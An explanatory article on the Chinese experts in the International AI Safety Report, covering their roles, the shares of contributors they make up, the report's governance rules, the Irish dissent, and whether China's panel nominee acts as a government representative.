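# Chinese experts in the International AI Safety Report

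## The report series and the bodies that produce it

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text and code to producing images. It summarizes existing research on the capabilities of these systems, their risks, and ways of reducing those risks, and it makes no policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs the series. The British government commissioned it after an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and still employs most of its support staff.

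China attended that summit and later nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, to the panel that comments on drafts. Bengio, the report's chair, chose the other Chinese experts. For the 2026 edition, he chose two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing as advisers and a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, as one of the writers.

### From the Bletchley summit to a standing report

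About 150 ministers, officials, heads of AI companies, academics and members of civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss "frontier AI", the usual term at the time for the most capable general-purpose models. On the first day, the attending countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to build a common scientific understanding of the risks. On the second day, they agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

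China, like the United States, is on the list of countries attached to the founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The list has 30 entries, including the European Union, so later documents refer loosely to "30 nations" at Bletchley. The statement committed the countries only to supporting the development of a report, before any of it had been written. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country had also committed to nominate experts.

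Sunak cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his inspiration, and Bengio makes the same comparison in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Both bodies synthesise existing research for governments, but their procedures differ. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio has the final say on the text of the AI report.

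The participating countries gave the report its mandate. Britain supplies the secretariat because no international organisation owned the project and Britain, which hosted the summit, offered to do the work. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio, and under the founding statement, the UK sets up a secretariat "as the host".

In January 2025 the UK government committed to providing the secretariat until the countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". Talks at the United Nations and among the national AI safety institutes were to inform that choice. A year later the secretariat had not moved to a long-term home, but it had added a second branch. In the second edition of the report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute (the former AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests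 advanced models) and five at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the report's copyright.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the first full edition, states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The UK government sponsors the report, so this claim deserves the same caution as any sponsor's account of its own conduct. The written rules give it some support, because they leave the wording to the chair. Public documents cannot settle whether officials in London or Beijing influenced the content informally.

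### What has appeared so far

The series consists of five publications: an interim report, two full editions, and two shorter "key updates" that came out between the editions.

| Date | Publication | Scope | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI | 75 experts |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks, and methods for mitigating them | 96 experts |
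| October 2025 | First key update | Advances in reasoning models and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling them | – |
| November 2025 | Second key update | Technical safeguards and risk management | 69 named authors |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities | Over 100 experts |

The report series has had three names, which makes older documents confusing. In the 2023 founding statement, it was a "State of the Science" report. In February 2024 British ministers renamed it the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, as the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* announced. It has been called the International AI Safety Report since the first full edition.

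The original plan was for a single report in two instalments, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The interim report kept to this timetable and went to the summit in Seoul. The full version slipped by a few weeks, to just before the Paris summit of February 2025. The UK government said in its release on the interim report that the final one would also draw on evidence from industry and civil society. The second edition came out shortly before a summit in India. The key updates are not tied to the summits because, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025, the field was moving too fast for an annual report to keep up.

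The official British page for the first full edition gives the number of experts as 100, while a copy of the Wikipedia article *International AI Safety Report* gives 96. The larger number looks like rounding. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 92 authors, including Zeng and the other members of the advisory panel, but according to its opening pages the panel provided only technical feedback. None of these totals is a count of the people who wrote the text, so a Chinese name in the author list shows that the person took part, but not which sentences they worked on.

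The report's scope has also changed. The founding statement promised a narrowly defined review of frontier AI, but by January 2025 the report also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The second edition drops all four and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier, though it keeps chapters on the labour market and human autonomy. Bengio's foreword attributes the narrowing to "extensive consultation", without naming who asked for what, and adds that a tighter report would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. If a subject that Chinese experts care about is missing from the 2026 edition, this general narrowing may explain its absence better than anything a Chinese participant did or failed to do.

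### Who does the work, and who appoints them

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short paper of principles and procedures, sets out the basic rules. Officials wrote it for the interim and first full reports and expected to review it before any further ones. The best evidence of how the 2026 edition was produced is therefore its own account of the process, which describes the same structure with a few additions.

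The chair is ultimately responsible for the report and makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and wording. The British government appointed Bengio in November 2023 and kept him on for 2025, and he also chaired the February 2026 edition.

The Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts and advises the chair. Each participating government nominates one member, and so do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The secretariat, not Bengio, assembles the panel from these nominations. Under rules published in February 2024, the panel gives feedback, and members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their view noted. In the announcement made the same day, Bengio said of the report that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing", which suggests a larger role than the rules give them.

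Official texts call the panel members both "representatives" and "nominees". "Nominee" is the safer word, because a government can nominate someone who does not speak for it. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, as it stood in July 2025, included people from government, industry and universities. The United States had nominated a lawyer in the Department of Commerce, and the EU had nominated an adviser in the European AI Office. Japan had nominated a Sony executive, and Brazil and China had each nominated a professor.

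The panel had 32 members in February 2024, representing 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the addition of the OECD brought it to 33 by January 2025. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) still gave the number of countries as 30 that November. The 2026 edition names only 29; China is still listed, but the United States is not, and the edition doesn't explain why. The list appears complete, even though the word "including" introduces it, because the abstract also gives the number of nations as 29.

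The chair appoints established researchers as senior advisers to guide the writers and review drafts. The 2026 edition has 24, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the two Tsinghua professors.

The writing group drafts the text. The chair appoints its members on the advice of the secretariat, which also recruits them. The 33 members in 2026 were two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers, and 24 others who contributed to the drafting. The researcher from Concordia AI is one of those 24.

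The secretariat manages the project. The UK government set it up, hosts it, and now shares the staffing with Mila. Most of its work is administrative, but it also collates the panel's comments on drafts and coordinates the resulting edits, so comments from nominees in China and elsewhere reach the writers through the secretariat. If a complete record of who requested which change exists, the secretariat presumably holds it.

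External reviewers are companies and civil society organisations that comment on a draft without having a seat on the panel. The secretariat organised this review for the first full report. For the second edition, in 2026, the reviewers were 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. No large Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the list, so any Chinese participation in that edition came almost entirely through individual experts. The writers also showed early drafts to subject specialists and thanked many informal reviewers by name.

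### The series since February 2026

As of early October 2026, the second edition appears to be the latest publication. Neither the chair's office nor the secretariat seems to have announced a third key update, a date for a third edition or a permanent home for the secretariat. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), last updated on 1 June 2026, still presented the February edition as the current one. It also names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's member of the panel, a seat that was vacant on the British list of July 2025. There is no sign of a panel list for a further edition, so it is unknown whether China's nominee will stay the same.

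Bengio also chairs the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI jointly with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, independent of any government, institution or company. They produced a first report for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026 and plan a fuller one for 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A merger of the panel and the International AI Safety Report is so far only speculation, though the UK government had tied the search for the report's long-term home partly to talks at the UN. Bengio has described the two efforts as complementary. For now, a Chinese scientist's seat on the UN panel is not evidence of a role in the International AI Safety Report.

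## Who counts as a Chinese expert, and who took part in each edition

If only people with employers in mainland China count, there were four Chinese experts in each of the three main editions, the same four each time. Yi Zeng, China's nominee, sat on the Expert Advisory Panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belonged to the writing group. Other definitions give other totals. If researchers in Hong Kong also count, for example, the number fell from six in May 2024 to four in February 2026.

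### Affiliation as the test

At least six groups of people could go by the name "Chinese experts":

- people whom the Chinese government nominated (Zeng)
- people who work for a university or research institute on the mainland (Zeng, Yao and Zhang)
- people who work for some other organisation based on the mainland (Ng)
- people who work in Hong Kong (Leila Khalatbari and Pascale Fung, whose entries in the interim report give the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology)
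- people of Chinese origin who work elsewhere
- foreign specialists on China (Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank)

A Chinese expert is most usefully defined as a contributor whom the Chinese government nominated or whose employer, as listed in the relevant edition, is in mainland China. The nomination criterion has not added anyone so far, because Zeng, whom the government nominated, also works for an institute in Beijing.

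Anyone can check affiliation, because the contributor lists name an employer for nearly everyone, though they never give nationality or birthplace. Affiliation is also more directly relevant to influence than ancestry is, since someone who works in Beijing is likely to know Chinese research and deal with Chinese authorities, wherever they were born.

Picking out Chinese-sounding names is an unreliable way to identify the report's Chinese experts. The author list that Bengio published with the 2026 edition includes both Yi Zeng, who holds China's seat on the panel, and Liming Zhu, who holds Australia's.

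The test has drawbacks, since it excludes a Chinese citizen at a foreign university who follows Chinese-language research closely and would include a foreigner with a job in Shanghai. Some people also have more than one affiliation. Zeng is both a professor and dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile on the website of the Singapore Conference on AI. Both posts are in Beijing, so the test gives the same result for either.

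Ng is harder to classify because she is also a research affiliate at Oxford. Her profile there, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, describes her as a senior program manager at Concordia AI, which it calls a "Beijing-based social enterprise". She counts as a Chinese expert here because all three main editions list her under Concordia AI alone. Her position still differs from that of the three professors, who work for state institutions.

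Hong Kong is part of China, but it should be listed separately from the mainland because it has its own legal system and funds its own universities. Combining the two would also hide the fact that the Hong Kong contributors left while the mainland ones stayed.

### Khalatbari, Fung and Singer

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), lists Khalatbari as a writer and Fung as a senior adviser, both under the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Khalatbari had the same role and affiliation in the first full report, and no role in any later publication.

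The interim report gave the university as Fung's affiliation and noted that she had contributed before taking up a role at Meta, the American technology company. In the January 2025 edition, the UK government kept the note about Meta but dropped the university. Going by the printed affiliation, Fung is a Hong Kong contributor in 2024 but not in 2025. She could fairly be counted in 2025 as well, because the credit is for work she did before joining Meta, presumably while she was still at the university. Counting her would raise the Hong Kong total for January 2025 from one to two and leave the mainland total unchanged.

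Singer joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, cites a June 2025 Carnegie study on how some of China's leading AI scientists built their own safety institute. Singer is the study's first author. Singer has expertise on China but no Chinese employer, and so does not count as a Chinese expert here.

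Singer still matters for any claim about influence, because Singer could have drafted any well-informed passage on Chinese AI policy in the 2026 edition just as easily as Ng could.

### The contributors, edition by edition

The table covers everyone who meets the definition, the two Hong Kong researchers, and the two Chinese organisations that the editions credit. A dash means that the publication lists no role for the person or organisation.

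| Person or organisation | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | First key update, October 2025 | Second key update, November 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Panel | Panel | Panel (name not printed) | Panel (name not printed) | Panel (name only in the separate author list) |
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
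| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua University | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Kwan Yee Ng, Concordia AI | Writer | Writer | – | – | Writer |
| Leila Khalatbari, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Writer | Writer | – | – | – |
| Pascale Fung, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (interim report only) | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | – | – | – |
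| Zhipu.ai | – | External reviewer | – | – | – |
| Concordia AI, as an organisation | – | Thanked for support and comments | – | – | – |

Zeng's place in the last three columns is an inference. The interim report and the first full report list the panel members, but the later publications refer readers to a web page.

Two other documents indicate that Zeng was China's nominee for the second edition. On 4 July 2025, when work on that edition had begun, the UK government published an updated panel list with Zeng as China's nomination. The list contains an error, giving South Korea's member, a professor in Seoul, the job title of Nigeria's member, but the author list of February 2026 supports Zeng's place on it. After the senior advisers, the author list has a block of 32 names in alphabetical order, including Zeng and known nominees such as the UN's Amandeep Gill and the EU's Juha Heikkilä.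 Bengio and colleagues list 32 countries and organisations with a nominee, so the block is almost certainly the panel.

Zeng very probably held the seat during the key updates too. Both updates refer readers to the panel for the 2026 report, and he was on that panel in both July 2025 and February 2026. There is no record of whether he sent comments on either update.

Ng wrote for neither update, whose writing teams were much smaller. The UK government lists 18 writers for the first key update, including lead writers, and 13 for the second. Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition, 15 worked on neither update, including Singer, so Ng's absence looks like an effect of the smaller format. Without her, no writer of either update had a listed employer in mainland China or Hong Kong, and Yao and Zhang were the only Chinese experts named in the updates.

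### Companies and other organisations

Zhipu.ai, a Beijing company that develops the GLM language models, reviewed a draft of the first full report. It was the only Chinese company among the 14 that did so, which included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The other 19 external reviewers came from civil society, and none appears to be Chinese. Neither Zhipu.ai's comments nor any changes the writers made in response are public.

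People at other Chinese companies were also interested in AI safety. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists Zhang Peng, the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as signatories of the statement from the Beijing meeting. But ByteDance did not review either full edition.

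The January 2025 edition names Concordia AI as Ng's employer and again in the acknowledgements, where the secretariat thanks it for "support, comments and feedback". The other six entries in that list are all individuals. Ng was already credited as a writer, so the separate thanks suggest that some of her colleagues also contributed, though the acknowledgement does not specify how.

By February 2026, Zhipu.ai was no longer on the list of reviewers, and no other mainland Chinese company had replaced it. The list had still grown, and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and Naver, had joined. Besides Zhipu.ai, only Shutterstock and the South African company Lelapa AI dropped out. Public documents do not explain why Zhipu.ai left. The company may have declined to take part, or the secretariat may not have asked it. The civil society list includes a group called AI Safety Asia, but it gives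 no locations and does not link the group to any country.

The interim report's acknowledgements list five organisations that provided comments. All are based in Britain, so organisations from every other country are missing, not just Chinese ones, and the list is not useful for comparison.

### Counts and shares

The official totals follow different counting rules. The interim report's total of 75 experts covers everyone on its contributor list except Bengio, while the January 2025 total of 96 includes him. The second edition's author list has 92 names: the chair, 33 writers, 24 senior advisers, 32 panel members and two advisers to the chair. This doesn't explain the official figure of "over 100".

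Chinese experts made up 4 of 75 contributors in 2024 and 4 of 96 in 2025, by the official totals. The table below counts named individuals in the same way for all three editions, including the chair but excluding secretariat staff and reviewers. "Writers" includes lead writers but not the scientific lead, which was a separate post in the first two editions.

| Chinese experts as a share of | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
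|---|---|---|---|
| All named contributors | 4 of 76 (5.3%) | 4 of 96 (4.2%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |
| Panel members | 1 of 32 (3.1%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
| Senior advisers | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 2 of 32 (6.3%) | 2 of 24 (8.3%) |
| Writers | 1 of 16 (6.3%) | 1 of 29 (3.4%) | 1 of 33 (3.0%) |
| All named contributors, if Hong Kong counts | 6 of 76 (7.9%) | 5 of 96 (5.2%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) |

If the true total for 2026 is above 100, the overall share for that edition is below 4%. The last row includes Fung as a Hong Kong contributor only in 2024. Including her in January 2025 as well would make the January 2025 figure 6 of 96.

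The number of Chinese experts stays at four, so the shares in the first four rows change only because the team sizes change. The writing group is the clearest case. It doubled between the interim report and the second edition, so Ng's share of it fell by half although her role stayed the same. Including Hong Kong makes the drop steeper for the writers alone, from two of 16 to one of 33.

Each country has one seat on the panel, so the panel row doesn't show China's weight. The senior advisers are more informative, because the chair could have chosen any number from any country. In 2026, seven of the 24 were at American universities, three at British ones and two at Tsinghua, and no other institution had more than one. Chinese academia therefore came third, well behind the United States but ahead of France, Germany and Canada. The two at Tsinghua, Yao and Zhang, were by then the only senior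 advisers at an Asian university. The interim report had two more, Fung in Hong Kong and Alice Oh at KAIST in South Korea.

China was less well represented among the writers, with a share of 3%. Ng appears to have been the only one of the 33 with an employer in Asia, and most of the others worked in Britain or North America. The low Chinese share therefore partly reflects how few of the writers had employers in Asia.

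The key updates do not name the panel's members, so only a partial count is possible. Yao and Zhang were two of the 23 senior advisers on both updates. They were two of the 42 people named as chair, writers or senior advisers on the first update, and two of the 37 on the second.

### Continuity and turnover

The fact that the same four people stayed is not very significant, because most of their colleagues did too. Of the 32 people on the panel in May 2024, 25 were in the author list of February 2026. Senior advisers changed somewhat more, but 16 of the original 26, including Yao and Zhang, served on all three main editions.

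Of the 16 people who wrote the interim report, only four, including Ng, also wrote the 2026 edition. The other three were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute in London. Daniel Privitera, the first lead writer, became an adviser to the chair, and the remaining 11 left the writing team. Since the chair appoints the writers, Ng's place in 2026 came from a new decision to include her.

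No one from a Hong Kong university has contributed since January 2025, probably because of the same turnover. Khalatbari was one of the 11 writers who left. Fung, who had moved to Meta by then, was one of ten senior advisers who left, along with Percy Liang of Stanford and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Neither departure suggests a decision about Hong Kong.

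## What panel members, advisers and writers can do to the text

Under the published rules, only the chair can keep a sentence in the report, or take it out, against everyone else's wishes. Panel members and senior advisers have to persuade him or the writers. The writers have the most direct access to the text because they write the first draft, but others then revise it. Of the four Chinese experts, only Zeng, China's nominee, can ask for his disagreement to appear in print, because he is a panel member.

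### The rules of February 2024

Under the principles and procedures that the UK government published in February 2024, the chair has the last word. The panel should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared, with the chair presiding, and its members comment on drafts through these meetings.

When members disagree about the content, the chair and the secretariat first look for a consensus. If they can't find one, the chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version, and a member who still disagrees may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Members have no vote or veto, unlike governments in the IPCC.

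The rules do not specify whether the writers see a member's original comment or only the secretariat's digest of it, whether the member gets a reply, or who words a printed dissent. The secretariat also advises the chair on making the report suitable for a policy audience, which could affect the wording of any passage. For the interim report, this advice came from a British government team that worked with one person from Mila.

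The writers are supposed to weigh scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence impartially, cite only high-quality sources, describe expert disagreement objectively and stay neutral on policy. A panel member's objection is therefore more likely to succeed if it is based on a solid paper than if it is based only on what a government would prefer.

### An objection to a sentence on loss of control

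Suppose a draft contains the invented sentence "AI systems could escape human control within ten years." A panel member objects that only a few forecasts support the ten-year figure and wants it removed. The table shows what happens to the objection under the 2024 rules and after publication, when those rules no longer apply.

| Stage | How the objection can succeed | How it can fail | What outsiders see |
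|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The member advises the chair to leave out predictions with dates, and he agrees | The chair wants the report to cover them | At most, a general statement of scope |
| Comments on drafts | The writers delete the figure or attribute it to "some experts" | The comment loses its point when the secretariat collates it, or the writers find it unconvincing | Nothing |
| Search for consensus | Other members agree, and the chair and secretariat broker new wording | The panel remains split | Nothing |
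| Chair's decision | Bengio sides with the member | Bengio keeps the sentence | Only the final wording |
| Near-final draft | Bengio changes the sentence after all, perhaps to avoid a printed dissent | The sentence stays | The objection, if the member asks for a note |
| After publication | The writers of the next edition revise the passage | The claim reappears | Any public statement by the member, and the differences between editions |

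The objection probably has the best chance of succeeding when the panel member first comments on a draft, because sentences are still easy to change. The writers can also compromise by presenting the claim as one side of a debate. The published editions treat loss of control in much this way. In the interim report, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that researchers debate how likely society is to lose control of general-purpose AI. The conclusion of the first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, contrasts experts who think the worst risks are decades away with others who see severe dangers within a few years.

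Readers can't tell whether a panel member asked for that kind of wording or the writers were following the principle that they should describe disagreement among experts. They also can't detect most failed attempts to change the text. If Bengio rejects an objection and the member doesn't ask for a note, the published page looks the same as it would if nobody had objected.

### How an adviser or a writer could change the same sentence

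A senior adviser's task is to give the writers "direction, advice, and support", so Yao or Zhang would not have to wait for a panel meeting. Yao could question the ten-year figure while the writers were still planning the passage, and suggest papers for them to read. His advice might carry extra weight because the chair had picked him for his expertise.

If the writers ignore an adviser's advice, the adviser has less recourse than a panel member would, because only panel members can have a dissent printed. The adviser is still listed as a contributor, and under the rules advisers and writers share credit for the report. A disclaimer partly offsets this. In the first two editions, it says the report "does not represent the views" of any individual in the writing or advisory groups. Since November 2025 the wording has been "does not necessarily represent", which allows for contributors who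 agree with the text.

Writers choose which studies to cite and how much space to give the sceptics. A writer such as Ng could also avoid the dispute by never writing "within ten years". But she could do these things only if she worked on that passage, and the contributor lists do not match writers to chapters. Only Elizabeth Seger, of the British think tank Demos, is labelled a "generalist writer" in the January 2025 list, which suggests that the others each worked on particular subjects. By 2026, a chapter lead, a lead writer or the chair could also have rewritten anything that Ng drafted.

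According to all three main editions, the independent experts writing the report had "full discretion" over its content, under the chair's leadership. This partly conflicts with the rule that gives the chair, Bengio, the final decision. Presumably the writers settle most of the wording among themselves, and Bengio steps in when they can't agree or when he objects to the result.

### The Irish dissent

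The interim report has a page near the end headed "Differing views". Both entries on it are from the Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who worked for Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

In the first, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as still open. But he thought the language could give readers the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

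In the second, he asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes, and to cover regulatory responses as well as technical ones. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system, and called their absence a significant omission. Both entries are in reported speech ("Noted concern that…"), so they may be someone else's summary of what he wrote.

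Seoighe later said in an interview in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over fundamental rights and that "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. This is an unusually clear public account of how a panel objection changed the text. He described himself as a conduit for Irish researchers, among them Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin. Leavy was not on the interim report's contributor list but was a senior adviser to the first full edition. Seoighe remembered her as part of the core writing group, but the contributor list does not support this. It is unclear whether her appointment was related to his dissent.

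The evidence for this success is Seoighe's own account, and he had some reason to present Ireland's part as useful. The change was probably small. The January 2025 contents list has no section on human rights, and Seoighe described the request as one for "a reference" to the effects on individuals and their rights.

The evidence on tone is even weaker. Between the interim report and the January 2025 edition, the opening section gained a sentence saying that AI helps people and organisations in most of its applications. This may be a response to the Irish complaint, but Bengio could have had other reasons to add it.

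Whatever Ireland gained on human rights did not last long, because in the second edition Bengio and colleagues left human rights and other broader concerns to other assessments. Even if a panel member wins an argument over a passage, the chair can later drop the whole subject by changing the report's scope.

### The missing Chinese dissent

Neither full edition lists a page of differing views in its contents. A dissent could still appear in a footnote, which the rules also allow, but there is no sign of one from Zeng or any other member.

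Zeng may have disagreed with parts of the report, since people who do so rarely have their disagreement printed. In May 2024, 31 of the 32 panel members had no dissent printed, yet the interim report says of its contributors, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The January 2025 edition repeats that sentence. The 2026 edition claims a high degree of convergence on the core findings, but also says that contributors differ on how fast capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether current safeguards are adequate.

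A member's silence is only weak evidence that he agreed with the interim report, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 16 of the 32 members disagreed with something important in it. One of them, Seoighe, went on record, which leaves 15 who disagreed among the 31 who stayed silent, or 48%. Learning that a particular member was silent would therefore lower the chance that he disagreed from 50% to 48%. The figure of 16 is invented, but with any other number the chance would still fall by about three percentage points at most.

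Members can have many reasons for staying silent. Some may have got the change they wanted, and others may never have commented on the passage in question. Printing a dissent is also risky, because the page gives the member's country next to the name and readers may take a personal opinion for a national position. That could matter to a Chinese nominee even if Beijing had given him no instructions. The UK government also expects panel members to promote the findings in their own countries, which is harder to do after objecting to them in print.

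Zeng's silence is evidence against the claim that he found the whole report unacceptable, because he had an easy way to say so and was still on the panel for the next two editions. It is weak evidence of what he thought about any particular sentence, including one on loss of control. A printed Chinese dissent would have been strong evidence of disagreement.

### From advice to "technical feedback only"

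Officials were due to review the procedures before the second full edition, but there is no public sign that the government revised them. The UK government's web page for the rules lists only one update since February 2024, on 4 July 2025, when officials replaced the list of panel members. According to the page, the second full report is forthcoming and members' dissenting views can still appear in the text, so the government kept presenting the old procedures as current.

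The report series' description of the panel did change. In his foreword to the 2024 interim report, Bengio thanked the panel for first shaping the scope and later commenting on the full draft. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in *First Key Update* that the panel had "provided technical feedback only". Bengio repeated the phrase in the second key update, and it appears again in the 2026 edition. The phrase dates from October 2025 at the latest and describes a narrower role than the one in Bengio's foreword.

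This does not necessarily mean that members lost any power. The phrase may be there mainly to reassure governments that a nominee's comments do not amount to approval, since the next sentence in all three publications says that neither the report nor its panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. If so, the members' work may not have changed.

The 2026 edition's description of its review process is better evidence of a change. The panel, the senior advisers and the external reviewers all commented on the same consolidated draft. The chair and the writers considered this feedback and used it "where appropriate". The description does not mention panel meetings, a search for consensus or the option to dissent. If it is complete, a comment from China's nominee now has the same formal standing as one from Microsoft or the Mozilla Foundation. But it is a short summary, and some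 of the older steps may have continued without being mentioned.

### Missing records

According to the principles, the process should be "open and publicly known", apart from confidential government matters, and the reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. The government has published the procedures and the names of the panel members. It does not appear to have published panel comments, meeting minutes, working drafts or replies to members, and there seem to be no public declarations of interest.

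The contributor lists are a poor substitute for such declarations because they leave out grants, shareholdings and unpaid posts with a government. They give each person's employer and occasionally mention a change of job, as with Paul Christiano, who advised on the interim report before joining the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, Bengio kept companies from contributing to the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited them to submit evidence for the next one.

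Without these records, outsiders can only compare one edition with the next to see what changed, and look for contributors who have spoken about their part in the changes. Only a statement like Seoighe's can connect a change to a person, and readers cannot check that statement against the original comment.

### The dispute over the chair's control

The best-known criticism of these rules came partly from people involved in the report. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop held that July by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It praised the interim report as the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. But it objected that the UK government had "unilaterally established the procedures" and given the chair full editorial control,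 and that only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, had taken part.

They were concerned about legitimacy, arguing that good science alone does not persuade governments to act on a report and that countries also need to see their own perspectives represented in it. This applies to China as much as to any other country on the panel. China could nominate a member but, on their account, had no say in what that member would be allowed to do.

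The same paper also contains a good case for leaving the wording to scientists. An IPCC report typically takes five to seven years, far too long for a field that changes as quickly as AI. Governments that help to draft a text may also water it down, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its climate predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues thought this danger was greatest where the evidence is most uncertain, as with the likelihood of future scenarios. A forecast about loss of control is one example.

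They therefore proposed two reports. Governments would help write a broad UN report over several years. An international group of independent academics would keep editorial control of an annual report on advanced AI, in which governments would have a limited role, such as endorsing the list of questions. The proposal keeps most of the independence that the British rules provide, but it gives control to a group instead of a single chair and asks for wider participation.

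Speed and independence are good reasons to give the chair the last word, but they do not justify keeping the panel's comments private after publication. Releasing the comments then would not slow the writers or give any government a veto, and it would let outsiders see how the chair used his authority.

The paper has 24 authors, including Ng, who had just helped to write the interim report, and Singer, who later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. Claire Dennis, one of its two lead authors, is listed as secretariat staff in the January 2025 edition. According to a note in the paper, authorship "does not imply agreement with every point" because there are so many authors. The complaint about the UK's procedures therefore cannot be attributed to Ng personally.

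## Whether China's panel member is a government representative or an independent scientist

Public documents show that the Chinese government nominated Yi Zeng to the Expert Advisory Panel and that a Chinese state institution employs him. They don't show whether Beijing can tell him what to say about a draft, or whether he thinks he speaks for China or only for himself. The evidence therefore supports calling him a government nominee, but not a "government representative" or an "independent expert". His public record looks most like that of a scientist who has his own views on AI risk and has not openly clashed with his government over them.

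### Four questions behind one word

Someone who calls a panel member a "representative" may have any of four questions in mind:

- Who nominated the person?
- Who employs them?
- Can anyone instruct them on what to say?
- In whose name do they speak?

A person's ties to a government don't determine whether they speak for it. In many countries the government appoints and pays judges but can't tell them how to rule. A lawyer in private practice may have built her career without the state's help, but when a ministry hires her, she speaks in its name and on its instructions.

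The panel also includes both government employees and people from outside government. Japan's nominee is a Sony executive, so if anyone can instruct him, it is presumably Sony. Saif Khan, the American member in January 2025, worked for the Department of Commerce, and his superiors there could presumably have told him what to say. Official texts call both men representatives.

A member's independence depends mainly on whether anyone can give them instructions and on whose behalf they speak. The public lists record members' nominations and employers, which are only clues to this.

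### The official wording

Official texts use "representative" and "nominee" interchangeably, so neither word is a reliable guide to a member's status. Mila's announcement of Bengio's appointment in November 2023, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, described a panel of "representatives". The UK government's rules of February 2024 referred to representatives from the nations and a nominee from the UN, but its web page for the interim report referred to nominees from the nations and a representative from the UN.

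The first full edition, which the UK government published in January 2025, has a panel "nominated by the governments" of 30 countries and is "the work of independent experts". Both statements can be true, because the claim of independence may cover only the writers, not the panel.

The wording of the 2026 edition is harder to reconcile. In the executive summary, Bengio and his co-authors credit "over 100 independent experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries", a group that plainly includes the panel. In the abstract, they write that 29 nations each "nominated a representative", and then that "these independent experts" had full discretion over the content.

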